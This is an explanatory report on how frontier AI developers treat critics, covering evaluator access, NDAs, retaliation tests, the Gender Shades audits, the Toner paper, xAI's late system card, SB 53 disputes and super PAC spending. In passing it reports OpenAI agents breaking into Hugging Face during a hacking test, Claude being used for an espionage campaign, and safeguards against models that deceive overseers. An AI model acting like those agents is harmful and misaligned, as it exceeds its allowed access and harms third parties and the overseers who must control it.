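# How AI companies respond to researchers who criticise their safety claims and methods

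## Who criticises AI companies, and what critics depend on

A handful of companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models and are known in the field as frontier developers. They usually release a major new model with a system card, a document that reports the tests they ran, the risks they found and the safeguards they added. Much of what the public knows about the safety of these models comes from system cards, which the developers write themselves. When other people dispute the claims in a system card, the developer sometimes fixes the fault and sometimes fires people or goes to court.

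Five kinds of critic recur in these disputes. Independent researchers, mostly at universities, test models using the access available to any customer. Contracted evaluators test a model, or review a company's safety practices, under an agreement with its developer. METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, does this kind of work. Watchdog nonprofits such as The Midas Project mostly compare what companies publish with what they promised. Former employees know how the company made its decisions until they left. Current employees who work with outsiders know what is happening now and can tell an evaluator which records are worth requesting. An outside evaluator is anyone who tests models or reviews safety practices without being on the developer's payroll, with or without a contract. An embedded evaluator is an outside evaluator who works inside the company with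 access close to an employee's.

People move between these positions. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a blanket ban on evaluators with past ties to a developer would be impractical and undesirable.

### Methods and intentions

Some criticism concerns methods, such as a weak test or a missing result. In 2025 Meta submitted a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to LM Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks chatbots by users' votes. Meta had tuned that version for conversational style, and it differed substantially from the model the public could download, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recounts. Critics can check this by comparing the two models, without knowing Meta's motives.

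Other critics question a company's intentions, saying it puts revenue before its stated mission. Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which was meant to keep very advanced AI from acting against people. When he left in May 2024, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed that the company had a lot more to do. Greg Brockman, its president, replied that OpenAI was willing to delay releases for safety reasons.

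That exchange could have gone on indefinitely, because outsiders have no way to measure which man described the company's priorities correctly. But OpenAI could answer part of Leike's charge with a figure. He complained that his team was struggling for computing power, and OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's total, as Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported.

A complaint about methods easily turns into one about intentions. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems for testing AI, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed did not know this, and it became public only on the day OpenAI announced the results of its o3 model. One worry is methodological, that a developer with the answers could train on them, even by accident, and another is that somebody kept quiet on purpose. Each needs its own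 evidence, and access to the answers does not show that anyone used them.

### What each kind of critic needs

| Critic | Depends on | What the company can grant or withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Independent researcher | Access to models, legal security, grants | The account, permission to test, some of the grants |
| Contracted evaluator | Early and deep access, future contracts, a name for independence | The access, the contract, any fee, often the right to publish |
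| Watchdog nonprofit | Donors, public documents, a name for accuracy | Its own disclosures; it can also impose legal costs |
| Former employee | Equity, freedom from legal claims, the next job | The exit terms, sometimes the equity, a reference |
| Current employee | Salary, internal access, colleagues' trust | Nearly all of it |

An independent researcher needs a working account and some assurance that using it for safety tests will not lead to a ban or a lawsuit. Companies' terms of service often prohibit this research, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), so a researcher who does it anyway risks both. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for a safe harbour, a promise or law that protects good-faith researchers from lawsuits and account suspension if they follow stated rules. Outsiders who look for security flaws in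 ordinary software already have similar protections.

A contracted evaluator depends on the company for permission to test its models. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) points out that companies control the terms of an outside evaluation whether they opt into it or commission and pay for it. Payment creates an obvious conflict of interest, but unpaid evaluators also depend on the company, because they will want access to its future models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes an implicit pressure to avoid findings that could jeopardise continued access. These incentives do not prove that any particular evaluator gave way.

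Regulation has made critics slightly less dependent on AI companies. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to undergo independent external evaluation if they can find qualified assessors. Meta had not signed the code as of January 2026.

Critics also depend on how deep their access goes, because some of the best evidence exists only inside the company. For example, a reasoning model writes intermediate text, called its chain of thought, before it answers. Overseers can read this text, but ordinary users commonly see only a summary. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedding independent evaluators with employee-like privileges. Embedded evaluators can see more, but the company still decides whom to admit. *Embedded Assessments* therefore proposes that the two sides settle access, information handling, independence and legal protection in their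 agreement before work starts. As one possible safeguard, it also suggests that colleagues who are not embedded periodically review the findings.

Former employees have inside knowledge, but they have often signed agreements that restrict what they can say. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) forbids sharing specified confidential information. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticising the other party, even with true or public information. People who refuse to sign can lose money. Transformer reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, said he gave up equity to stay free to criticise the company.

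Kokotajlo was one of thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in June 2024. They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies that might be failing to address them. They said ordinary whistleblower law helped little because it focuses on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*, OpenAI replied that it had an anonymous integrity hotline and a safety committee led by board members and its own safety leaders. Both direct concerns to the company, while the letter had also asked for a way to raise them with regulators and an independent body.

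The signatures on that letter show critics' dependence on their employers more clearly than its text does. All four signatories who then worked at OpenAI withheld their names. The only current employee to sign by name was Neel Nanda, at Google DeepMind.

Critics who know more about an AI company tend to depend on it more, so the people best placed to correct its safety claims are also the ones it can most easily hurt. A current employee stands to lose both a salary and a career. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reported that three OpenAI safety researchers lost their jobs in autumn 2026. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information, while the researchers said they were fired for speaking out or working with outside researchers. A watchdog nonprofit needs almost nothing from the company, but it knows little that is not already public.

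### What companies do, and what they may defend

A company's mildest response to criticism is to act on it, by correcting the system card or rerunning the test. It can also dispute the finding, or question the critic's motives or funders. Its executives can give money to a super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates.

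A company can also use its control over access to respond more quietly. It can suspend an account, decline to renew an evaluation, or insist that information be removed from a report before it comes out. It can choose which outside research to fund and which of its own researchers' papers to release, and it can discipline or dismiss staff. It can also sue a critic or serve a third-party subpoena, a legally binding demand for documents or testimony from someone who is not a party to the lawsuit. OpenAI served such subpoenas on several nonprofit critics in 2025. A critic who is sued for speaking on public matters may be protected by an anti-SLAPP law, which lets a defendant end such a lawsuit early, but not every US state has one.

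A company can end a researcher's project by not answering an email about access to its next model, while a public insult may do the researcher no harm, so how public a response is is a poor guide to how much harm it does.

Several of these measures protect things that a company has every right to protect, most clearly trade secrets. When Anthropic gave METR staff "employee-like access" in 2026, it told employees not to share model architectures (the internal designs of its models) because of the risk of leaks, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times. The *Right to Warn* signatories themselves accepted that companies should keep their trade secrets.

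Companies also have security concerns. A detailed account of how to get round a safeguard shows others how to do it, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds it still unclear how to balance meaningful access against the risks of misuse, theft and disclosure of sensitive material. A company is also entitled to correct false statements about its product, and to gather evidence for a lawsuit it is fighting, including from outsiders who hold relevant documents, even if they have criticised the company.

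Each of these interests also makes a good excuse. "Sensitive information", for example, can mean a trade secret or something embarrassing.

### Telling retaliation from self-defence

Retaliation is harm done to a person because that person raised a concern. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) tells its whistleblower investigators to look for four elements: the employee did something the law protects, the employer knew or suspected it, the employee suffered an adverse action, and the protected activity caused the adverse action. An adverse action is anything that could dissuade a reasonable employee from speaking up. This focus on deterrence connects retaliation to the chilling effect, in which people give up lawful speech or research because they fear the consequences.

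The tests below are a good way to reason about how AI companies treat their critics, even where OSHA's rules don't apply. Those rules cover employees under particular statutes. An academic with a suspended account is not an employee, and a company can fail every test without breaking a law.

The first things to examine are the employer's stated reason and the evidence for it. OSHA's investigators ask whether the misconduct happened and, if it did not, whether the employer honestly believed that it had. The employer's belief matters in disputes over leaks, since a company can accuse the wrong person in good faith. Reasons that change over time count against the employer. However, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US law against workplace discrimination, cautions in its 2016 guidance that an explanation may change innocently when new facts emerge, and that an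 employer may give a false reason to hide something embarrassing but unrelated to reprisal.

How an employer treated other staff who broke the same rules can help show whether a dismissal was retaliation. The EEOC gives two hypothetical cases. In the first, a saleswoman with a decade of excellent reviews gives a statement supporting a colleague's harassment claim, and the store soon fires her for swapping a shift without 48 hours' notice. Same-day swaps were common there and managers had allowed them, so retaliation is a fair inference. In the second, an office manager posts online that she needs a discrimination lawyer, and the company fires her after management sees the post. But she had worked extensive unauthorised overtime, repeatedly broken finance rules that the company enforced against others, and already received written warnings. Her claim fails, even though her employer, like the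 saleswoman's, knew about the protected act before dismissing her.

The next test is whether the company's response is proportionate. In its manual's passage on injury reporting, OSHA asks whether the discipline looks excessive for the interest the employer asserts. By that test, permanently banning a whole laboratory over a query is harder to justify than suspending an account for a day to check the same query for misuse. It also matters whether the company had less harmful means available. OSHA and the EEOC do not set this out as a separate test, but courts ask something similar when a government restricts speech. For example, if one paragraph of an evaluator's report contains a trade secret, the company can ask the evaluator to remove that paragraph and let the rest be published.

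Statutes differ on how far criticism must have contributed to an employer's action for that action to count as retaliation. Under a "but-for" standard, the claim fails if the employer would have done the same thing anyway. Under many of the laws OSHA enforces, protected criticism need only have contributed in some way, and the employer then avoids liability only by showing with clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way regardless. The same dismissal can therefore be retaliation under one law and lawful under another. People who argue about these cases in public rarely say which standard they mean.

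The remaining evidence is timing, which is usually the first thing outsiders learn and sometimes the only thing. OSHA gives timing particular weight when nothing happened between the criticism and the company's action that would justify the action by itself, but timing alone proves little.

The company may already have been planning the step. In *Clark County School District v. Breeden* (2001), an employer transferred an employee a month after receiving her lawsuit. It had been considering the transfer before it learned of the suit, and the US Supreme Court held that going ahead was "no evidence whatsoever of causality", as quoted in a law firm's note, *Supreme Court Decision Provides More Support for Summary Judgment in Title VII Cases*.

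When someone criticises a company often, the company's unrelated actions will also tend to follow criticism by chance. Suppose a critic publishes at random moments, once every thirty days on average. The chance that an unrelated action by the company falls within thirty days after a piece of criticism is 1 − e⁻¹, or about 63%. For a critic who posts every week, it is close to certain. A serious incident can also give employees a reason to speak up and the company a reason to look for leaks in the same fortnight.

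A long gap between a protected act and a dismissal does not rule out retaliation. The EEOC cites a case in which the gap was eleven months, and the court still found a causal link because the supervisor had said he meant to "get back at" the people who had supported the complaint.

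## How companies answer a critical finding

The best-measured case of companies answering outside criticism predates today's chatbots and concerns software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. Several large companies were selling this software to other businesses in the late 2010s. Researchers measured its errors, named the companies when they published the results, and later tested the products again.

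### The Gender Shades audit

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a product of the Chinese company Megvii. The researchers needed no special access because any developer could rent the classifiers over the internet. None of the companies reported accuracy on existing gender benchmarks in their documentation.

The usual test sets for face software consisted mostly of light-skinned people (79.6% in one, 86.2% in another), so a gender classifier could fail on dark-skinned faces and still score well. Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced set from the official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They picked countries with many women in parliament, whose populations were towards the lighter or darker end of the range of skin colour. A dermatologist rated each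 face on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale of skin types, and the researchers grouped the first three types as lighter and the last three as darker. They counted how often each classifier got the gender wrong for darker women, darker men, lighter women and lighter men.

The classifiers were right for 88% to 94% of faces overall, but they misclassified 20.8% to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, compared with at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

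Photo quality could have explained some of this gap, since the European parliaments tended to publish sharper pictures. So Buolamwini and Gebru also looked at South Africa alone, where photo quality was consistent and skin types varied most. Microsoft's classifier made no mistakes there on men or lighter-skinned women, but it misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women.

The researchers sent the companies the paper on 19 December 2017 with the company names removed, and the results became public with the names included in February 2018. Security researchers handle software flaws in much the same way, giving the vendor some time before telling the public.

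In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) ran the same photographs through the three classifiers again on 21 August 2018, and added two more classifiers, from Amazon and a small company called Kairos. By then, all three of the original companies had released new versions. IBM released its version 66 days after receiving the first audit's paper, Microsoft after 189 days and Face++ after 190.

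The table shows the percentage of faces in each group that a classifier assigned to the wrong gender in 2017 and 2018. Amazon and Kairos have figures only for 2018.

| Company | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (named in 2018) | 20.8 → 1.5 | 6.0 → 0.3 | 1.7 → 0.3 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Face++ (named in 2018) | 34.5 → 4.1 | 0.7 → 1.3 | 6.0 → 1.0 | 0.8 → 0.5 |
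| IBM (named in 2018) | 34.7 → 17.0 | 12.0 → 0.6 | 7.1 → 2.4 | 0.3 → 0.3 |
| Amazon (not named) | 31.4 | 1.3 | 7.1 | 0.0 |
| Kairos (not named) | 22.5 | 1.3 | 6.4 | 0.0 |

### Did naming the companies cause the improvement?

Measuring the effect of naming companies would require subtracting the improvement of the unnamed companies, Amazon and Kairos, from that of the named companies over the same period. The table does not allow this comparison because nobody ran this test on Amazon's or Kairos's products in 2017.

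Even without the missing figure, the named companies very probably improved more than Amazon and Kairos. The named companies cut their error rates on darker-skinned women by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. To have improved as much, Amazon's classifier would have had to be wrong about 49% to 62% of these women in 2017, which is about as bad as guessing at random, or worse. Kairos would have had to start at 40% to 53%, well above the worst result in the first audit.

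It is harder to say whether the companies improved because they were named. Ruchir Puri, chief architect of IBM's Watson, said in MIT News' *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems* that IBM had been working on its new model for eight or nine months and that the model was not specifically a response to the paper. If he was right, the work began around the middle of 2017, months before IBM received the results. He also said IBM had directly addressed the questions Buolamwini raised, including her benchmark. The audit may therefore have changed what IBM tested, or when it released the model, without being the reason IBM built it.

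A second problem would remain even with perfect data from 2017. The three companies received a private warning and then bad press, and their competitors were criticised at the same time. Any of these could have prompted them to act, and the comparison cannot separate the effects. The researchers also did not choose the follow-up companies at random. They picked Amazon because it was promoting face recognition to police, and Kairos because its chief executive had already responded publicly, in writing, to the first audit. That response makes Kairos a questionable control, even though the audit did not name it.

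The improvement was also narrow. A classifier that does better on 1,270 parliamentarians may not do better on blurred pictures of other people, and guessing gender is a different task from deciding whether two photographs show the same person. In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) examined 189 algorithms for the second task and found that false matches could be 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white faces, depending on the algorithm.

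### Amazon disputes the method

Amazon was the only large company in the follow-up that disputed the result. In AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at Amazon's cloud division, called the research misleading and made four main objections.

- The researchers had tested facial analysis, which describes a face, and drawn conclusions about facial recognition, which matches a face to a person. Amazon's product, Rekognition, does the two with different technology.
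- They had not said what confidence threshold they used. Rekognition attaches a confidence score to each answer, and Amazon recommended that police ignore matches below 99%.
- They had used an old version, from before a significant update in November 2018.
- Amazon's own test of the new version, on more than 12,000 images of men and women from six ethnic groups, had found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups.

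He added that Amazon could not reproduce the results, and that the researchers had not taken up its offers to collaborate.

The think tank ITIF also raised the confidence objection in its *Note to Press* (2019). It conceded that some systems had been less accurate on darker and female faces, but said the study overstated the problem by ignoring the software's confidence in each answer.

Buolamwini answered in a long post, summarised in Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*. She argued that any system that analyses faces needs testing for bias, and that police can use a gender label to narrow a search. She asked how many customers had moved to the new version, since customers often keep running old ones. She also said that Amazon had not described the people in its test set well enough for anyone to judge the result,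 and that the software can give a wrong answer a high confidence score.

Researchers defended her in an open letter in April 2019. According to DevClass, they wrote that the audit was never presented as a measure of face recognition accuracy and was meant to show that such products need to be tested across groups.

Wood's first objection is correct that a gender test does not measure how often Rekognition would match an innocent person to a mugshot. But Amazon also sold the gender feature, and the objection does not show that the feature worked. His point about the update is fair, but it applies only to the new version, not the one customers were using in August 2018.

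The objection about confidence thresholds is the most interesting, because IBM's figures show how a threshold can lower the reported error rate. IBM reran the audit on its new model and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while the auditors measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only the answers in which its classifier was at least 99% confident. In the first audit, IBM's classifier had been almost fully confident about lighter faces, but its confidence about darker-skinned women had ranged down to about 75%. A high threshold would therefore exclude far more answers about darker-skinned women, lowering the error rate but leaving the people the software used to misclassify without an answer.

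Wood also reported that Amazon's system made no false matches at 99% confidence in a test against a million images. Any matching system can achieve that if its threshold is high enough, so the result means little without the number of true matches the system missed, which he did not give.

Amazon had itself been unclear about the right threshold. In July 2018, responding to an earlier test by the American Civil Liberties Union, a spokesperson said Amazon advised police to use 95% or higher. An Amazon blog post on the same day said 99%, as POGO's *About Face* recounts. Police did not necessarily follow the advice either. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, a customer that Amazon held up as a good example, told Gizmodo that it used no threshold. It later explained that it treated matches only as leads and that officers made the decisions.

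Amazon never conceded the argument, but in June 2020, during nationwide protests over racism and policing, it stopped police use of Rekognition for a year. In *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*, Amazon said the pause would give Congress time to pass rules. In May 2021 it extended the ban "until further notice" and, according to Common Dreams (2021), gave no reason. Campaigners had used the auditors' work in their case against police use, but Amazon did not credit that work for its decision, and the protests are an obvious alternative explanation.

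### Altman and the Toner paper

Amazon at least argued in public, where others could check its reasoning, whereas Sam Altman responded to a critical paper in 2023 by emailing his colleagues.

In October 2023 Helen Toner, who was then on OpenAI's board and worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, published *Decoding Intentions* with two co-authors. The paper is about how governments and companies can make their promises believable. Its central idea is the costly signal, a statement or action that is credible because the sender would lose something by going back on it. A chapter on AI companies credited OpenAI for publishing a system card with GPT-4, but said that the launch of ChatGPT had overshadowed that signal and pushed competitors to hurry. By contrast, the chapter said, Anthropic had held back its chatbot Claude to avoid feeding a race, giving up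 an early lead.

The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Altman had complained to Toner about the paper and then told colleagues by email that he had reprimanded her. He thought the paper was dangerous for OpenAI because the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company and criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight. Toner defended it as an academic paper. Altman's worry had some basis, since directors owe duties to the organisations they govern and an investigator could well quote a director's published criticism. But neither his objection nor Toner's defence addressed whether the paper was right about ChatGPT.

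The New Yorker reported the following month that Altman had then approached other directors one by one about replacing Toner, and that some of them felt he had misrepresented their colleagues as already in favour. A person familiar with his thinking told the magazine that he had been clumsy but had not tried to manipulate the board. On 17 November the board dismissed him, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned within five days, and Toner left the board as part of the settlement. The paper was one of several disputes between them, so her departure can't be attributed to the paper alone. OpenAI did not publish a rebuttal of the paper's comparison with Anthropic. Most people heard of the argument only because of the board crisis.

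### xAI's missing safety report

Staff at two competitors criticised xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, after it released its Grok 4 model without a system card on 9 July 2025. Boaz Barak, a Harvard professor then working on safety at OpenAI, wrote on X that xAI's handling of safety was "completely irresponsible". Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the release reckless and said it broke with other leading developers' practice.

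Both critics had an obvious interest in making xAI look bad, but their central claim was easy to check, since anyone could look for the document and find that it was missing. Marks also admitted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had problems with their own releases, which would have been hard to deny. That spring Google had taken weeks to publish a full safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI had published no system card for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model.

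Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. His reply answered the suspicion that xAI had done no testing, but it included no results for outsiders to examine.

xAI published a model card, its name for a system card, dated 20 August, six weeks after the release. It reported how often Grok 4 refused harmful requests, how well it resisted hijacking by hidden instructions, how often it lied under pressure, and how much it knew that would help someone build biological or chemical weapons or attack computers. The card ran to a few pages, while Anthropic's card for its Claude 4 models that May had run to more than a hundred. When xAI released Grok 4.1 in November, a card came out with it.

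The critics got most of what they asked for, but it is uncertain whether they caused it. At the end of July, xAI had also said it would sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, so it already had a reason to prepare its safety paperwork. Publishing also took little work if Hendrycks was right that xAI already had the results.

### The dispute over California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turned some of these voluntary practices into law. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, though each company largely decides what its framework contains. A critic can therefore accuse a developer of breaking the law if it violates its own framework. The law also protects whistleblowers.

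In February 2026, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, its new model for writing software, without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required. Fortune covered the allegations in *OpenAI violated California's AI safety law* (2026). OpenAI had treated the model as "High" risk in cybersecurity, the first of its launches to get that rating. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring, at that level, safeguards against a model that deceives its overseers or works against them.

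OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". It argued that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that the company had meant the extra safeguards to apply only when a model combined High cyber capability with the ability to act on its own over long periods. It judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

OpenAI had released the model with some protections. Its system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, describes safety training specific to the model and controls that let users decide which websites the coding agent may reach. The dispute was over whether the framework required more. OpenAI's reading is possible, but a company that writes a rule, breaks the plain reading of it and then explains what it meant asks for a lot of trust. Under SB 53, OpenAI could have amended the framework before the release and published a justification, which would have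 been far more convincing.

The watchdog's allegation against OpenAI is unproven. Only California's attorney general, who enforces the law, or a court could settle it, however confident OpenAI is. Fortune reported that a violation could cost OpenAI millions of dollars in fines and might become the first test of the law.

In July the same critic put a similar question to OpenAI and got less of an answer. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking ability. The Midas Project's founder said that, on a plain reading of OpenAI's framework, the models had reached "Critical", the level above High. According to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), OpenAI did not respond to specific questions on this point. A spokesperson instead called the incident unprecedented and an important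 moment for AI safety. OpenAI did not reply to KQED's request for comment, but told Bloomberg that it had been in contact with law enforcement.

A company can reasonably say little during an investigation, when an early answer may be wrong and lawyers will scrutinise it. But OpenAI could not leave the question open indefinitely, because the rating determined which safeguards its own rules required. In a letter on 4 August, state attorneys general (2026) told OpenAI that it may have violated state and federal law, including consumer-protection law. Unlike journalists and watchdogs, attorneys general can compel answers.

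The July intrusion shows how much can depend on a company's private judgement of how long its models can act alone. Other models carried out the intrusion, so it does not show that OpenAI misjudged GPT-5.3-Codex in February.

### Endorsing the criticism

A company can respond to critics by agreeing with them. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter about the speed at which companies develop the most capable AI. By the reasoning in Toner's paper, such an endorsement is a weak signal, because signing requires almost no sacrifice at the time and outsiders will struggle to tell later whether the company kept to what it signed.

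The two companies' commitment in September to embed independent evaluators is stronger, because outsiders can check whether the evaluators arrive, what access they get and whether they may publish. The commitment came two months after the letter, but the timing alone doesn't show that the letter led to it. But that autumn, also after the endorsement, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, which it attributed to mishandled information. A company can sincerely want the industry to slow down and still treat its own critics badly, so an endorsement is poor evidence of how it will respond to the next critical finding.

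### What went with a correction

These cases are a biased sample because they are the famous ones. Companies probably fix many other faults quietly after a private email. There are also so few cases here that any pattern in them is only a guess.

Companies seem more likely to concede a criticism when it rests on a repeatable test. The makers of the face classifiers could run the auditors' benchmark themselves and see their error rates fall, and xAI's critics only had to look for a document. There is no such test for Toner's charge that ChatGPT's launch had made competitors hurry. But a good test does not guarantee a concession, since Amazon faced the same benchmark as IBM and disputed it. The audit may still have led to a better product, because Amazon said it had improved Rekognition in November 2018, but no one outside the company could tell whether the two were connected.

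Naming a company does not by itself explain why some findings lead to corrections. Toner's paper and the Midas Project both named OpenAI, and neither got a correction. Gender Shades was unusual because it named three competitors at once and rated them on the same scale, so each could see the others getting ahead.

What a company would have to do or admit to resolve the criticism seems to matter more. IBM needed better training data and a new model, which it was already building, and xAI needed to write up tests it had apparently run. OpenAI could not undo the launch of ChatGPT, and agreeing with the Midas Project would have meant admitting that it had broken the law.

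Customers can push a company to fix a fault, but only if they care about it, and Amazon said it had received no reports of police misusing Rekognition. Regulators make it riskier for companies to ignore critics, but also riskier to admit that the critics were right. SB 53 would lead companies to make more corrections if developers that promptly admitted and fixed a breach could expect smaller fines than those that denied it.

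## Attacks on critics' motives and spending on elections

A company that cannot refute a finding, or would rather not discuss it, can attack the motives of whoever produced it, which lets people discount the finding without testing it. By contrast, when Amazon disputed the audit of its face software, it had to discuss thresholds and test images.

Casting doubt on a researcher's motives can remove most of a warning's effect. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous, and a researcher warns that it is. If the researcher would give that warning about 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, the listener should now put the danger at about 69%. Then someone persuades the listener that the researcher earns a living from alarm and would give the same warning about 60% of safe models. The listener's estimate should fall to about 27%. If the listener comes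 to believe the researcher would warn just as often about safe models as dangerous ones, it should fall back to 20%.

Even a completely successful attack on a critic's motives only returns listeners to what they thought before they heard the criticism. It gives them no reason to think the model is safe, though people often treat it as one. The attack also works only on listeners who were relying on the researcher's word. Microsoft, for example, could test its own classifier on the Gender Shades photographs, and the error rate would be the same whatever Buolamwini's motives were.

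### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when rules come to serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Leading AI developers are accused of exaggerating the dangers of AI to get rules that only they can afford to follow. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups in US AI politics, summarises the view of the donors who oppose regulation as "regulation entrenches incumbents and helps China".

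A law can burden start-ups more than large companies. If following it costs $1 million a year, that is 10% of revenue for a start-up earning $10 million and 0.02% for a company earning $5 billion. Whether a particular law has this effect depends on its text. California's SB 53 puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so most of them don't apply to start-ups.

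In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI and crypto czar, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and blamed it for the wave of state AI laws. He was answering an essay in which Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, described his own fear of the technology. Because Sacks spoke for the government, which can regulate a company or stop buying from it, his accusation was more threatening than a competitor's would have been.

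Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that start-ups were among its most important customers and that SB 53 exempts smaller companies. This is a good answer about SB 53, but it doesn't establish what Anthropic hopes to gain from other laws. Even if Anthropic did gain from them, that wouldn't prove bad faith, since a company can profit from a rule it sincerely believes is necessary.

The next month Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model to carry out most of an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations. Senator Chris Murphy cited the report as a reason to regulate AI urgently. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied on X: "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture." He said these people were using "dubious studies" so that open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, would be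 "regulated out of existence".

LeCun had an interest of his own, because Meta gave away its Llama models. His theory also fits the report badly. The hackers had used Claude, which nobody can download, so the story reflected badly on Anthropic's own product and was an odd way to make open models look dangerous. But Anthropic had left out the technical traces that would have let other security teams confirm the attack, so readers had to take much of its account on trust. That made it reasonable to ask about Anthropic's motives, and the question would have mattered less if Anthropic had published more evidence.

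### Donors and fear

Other attacks concern who pays the critics. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* accuses "AI doomsayers" of building a "fake grassroots movement" to infiltrate the American right. "EA" is effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Its donors have funded much of the research on AI risk. The article describes carefully arranged gatherings that produced a declaration, whose signatories included the AFL-CIO, a federation of trade unions, and the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck.

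Yet the same article grants that Bannon's and Beck's scepticism might be genuine and rooted in years of commentary. It objects that the organisers "harvested" these views. That is a much weaker charge than the headline's, since people who already held an opinion did not get it from a donor.

A company may also name a competitor as the hidden funder of its critics, as OpenAI did when it suspected Elon Musk of being behind some of the nonprofits that criticised it.

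The charge of spreading unfounded fear combines a claim about evidence with a claim about motive. Discourse Magazine (2024) used the heading "Fact-Free Fearmongering" for part of an essay on AI "doomers". The essay also told readers that, before accepting the apocalypse as inevitable, they should ask why people tell this story so often. It is fair to ask whether the facts are missing, and a critic can answer by producing some. But explaining why the story is popular would not show whether it is true.

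### When a funding link is evidence

A critic's funding is relevant when readers have to take the critic's word for a claim. If an evaluator reports that a model behaved dangerously in a private test, readers cannot repeat the test, so they should want to know whether a rival of the developer paid for it. The link is more worrying if the funder gains from that particular finding, could have withdrawn the money after a different one, or was not disclosed. It is nearly irrelevant when anyone can check the claim, as with xAI's missing system card.

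Funding can also determine which questions critics study. A donor who pays only for work on catastrophic risk will get many reports on that subject, perhaps all of them accurate, and none on wages. Researchers who depend on a few grant-makers are open to this complaint, but it concerns the field as a whole and is no reason to disbelieve any one report.

Critics of the industry also attack motives, often less carefully than they should. QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future*, a campaign against AI money in politics, says that "ChatGPT & Palantir" built a super PAC to buy elections. Federal filings show a more complicated mix of donors and amounts.

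### Leading the Future

Leading the Future, a super PAC network, launched in August 2025 and planned to spend $100 million on the 2026 midterm elections. Fortune (2025) reported that it would support friendly candidates from both parties and oppose those it saw as holding back the AI industry.

The network's largest donors were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, who together gave $50 million, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, who gave $25 million, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). Andreessen Horowitz is an investor in OpenAI. The network claimed to have raised $125 million in 2025, while its main committee's federal filing showed $50.3 million, according to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026).

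Leading the Future copied Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024 to reward its friends and punish its opponents. The network's two leaders are Josh Vlasto, who had been Fairshake's spokesperson, and Zac Moffatt, a Republican digital strategist. Below the main committee, Think Big handles Democratic candidates and American Mission handles Republicans. Building the Future, added later, supports data centres.

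Gold (2025) reported in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* that one of the network's first advertisements did not mention AI directly. It supported Chris Gober, a Republican running for Congress in Texas, as a "Trump conservative" and referred to American technology investment and the race with China.

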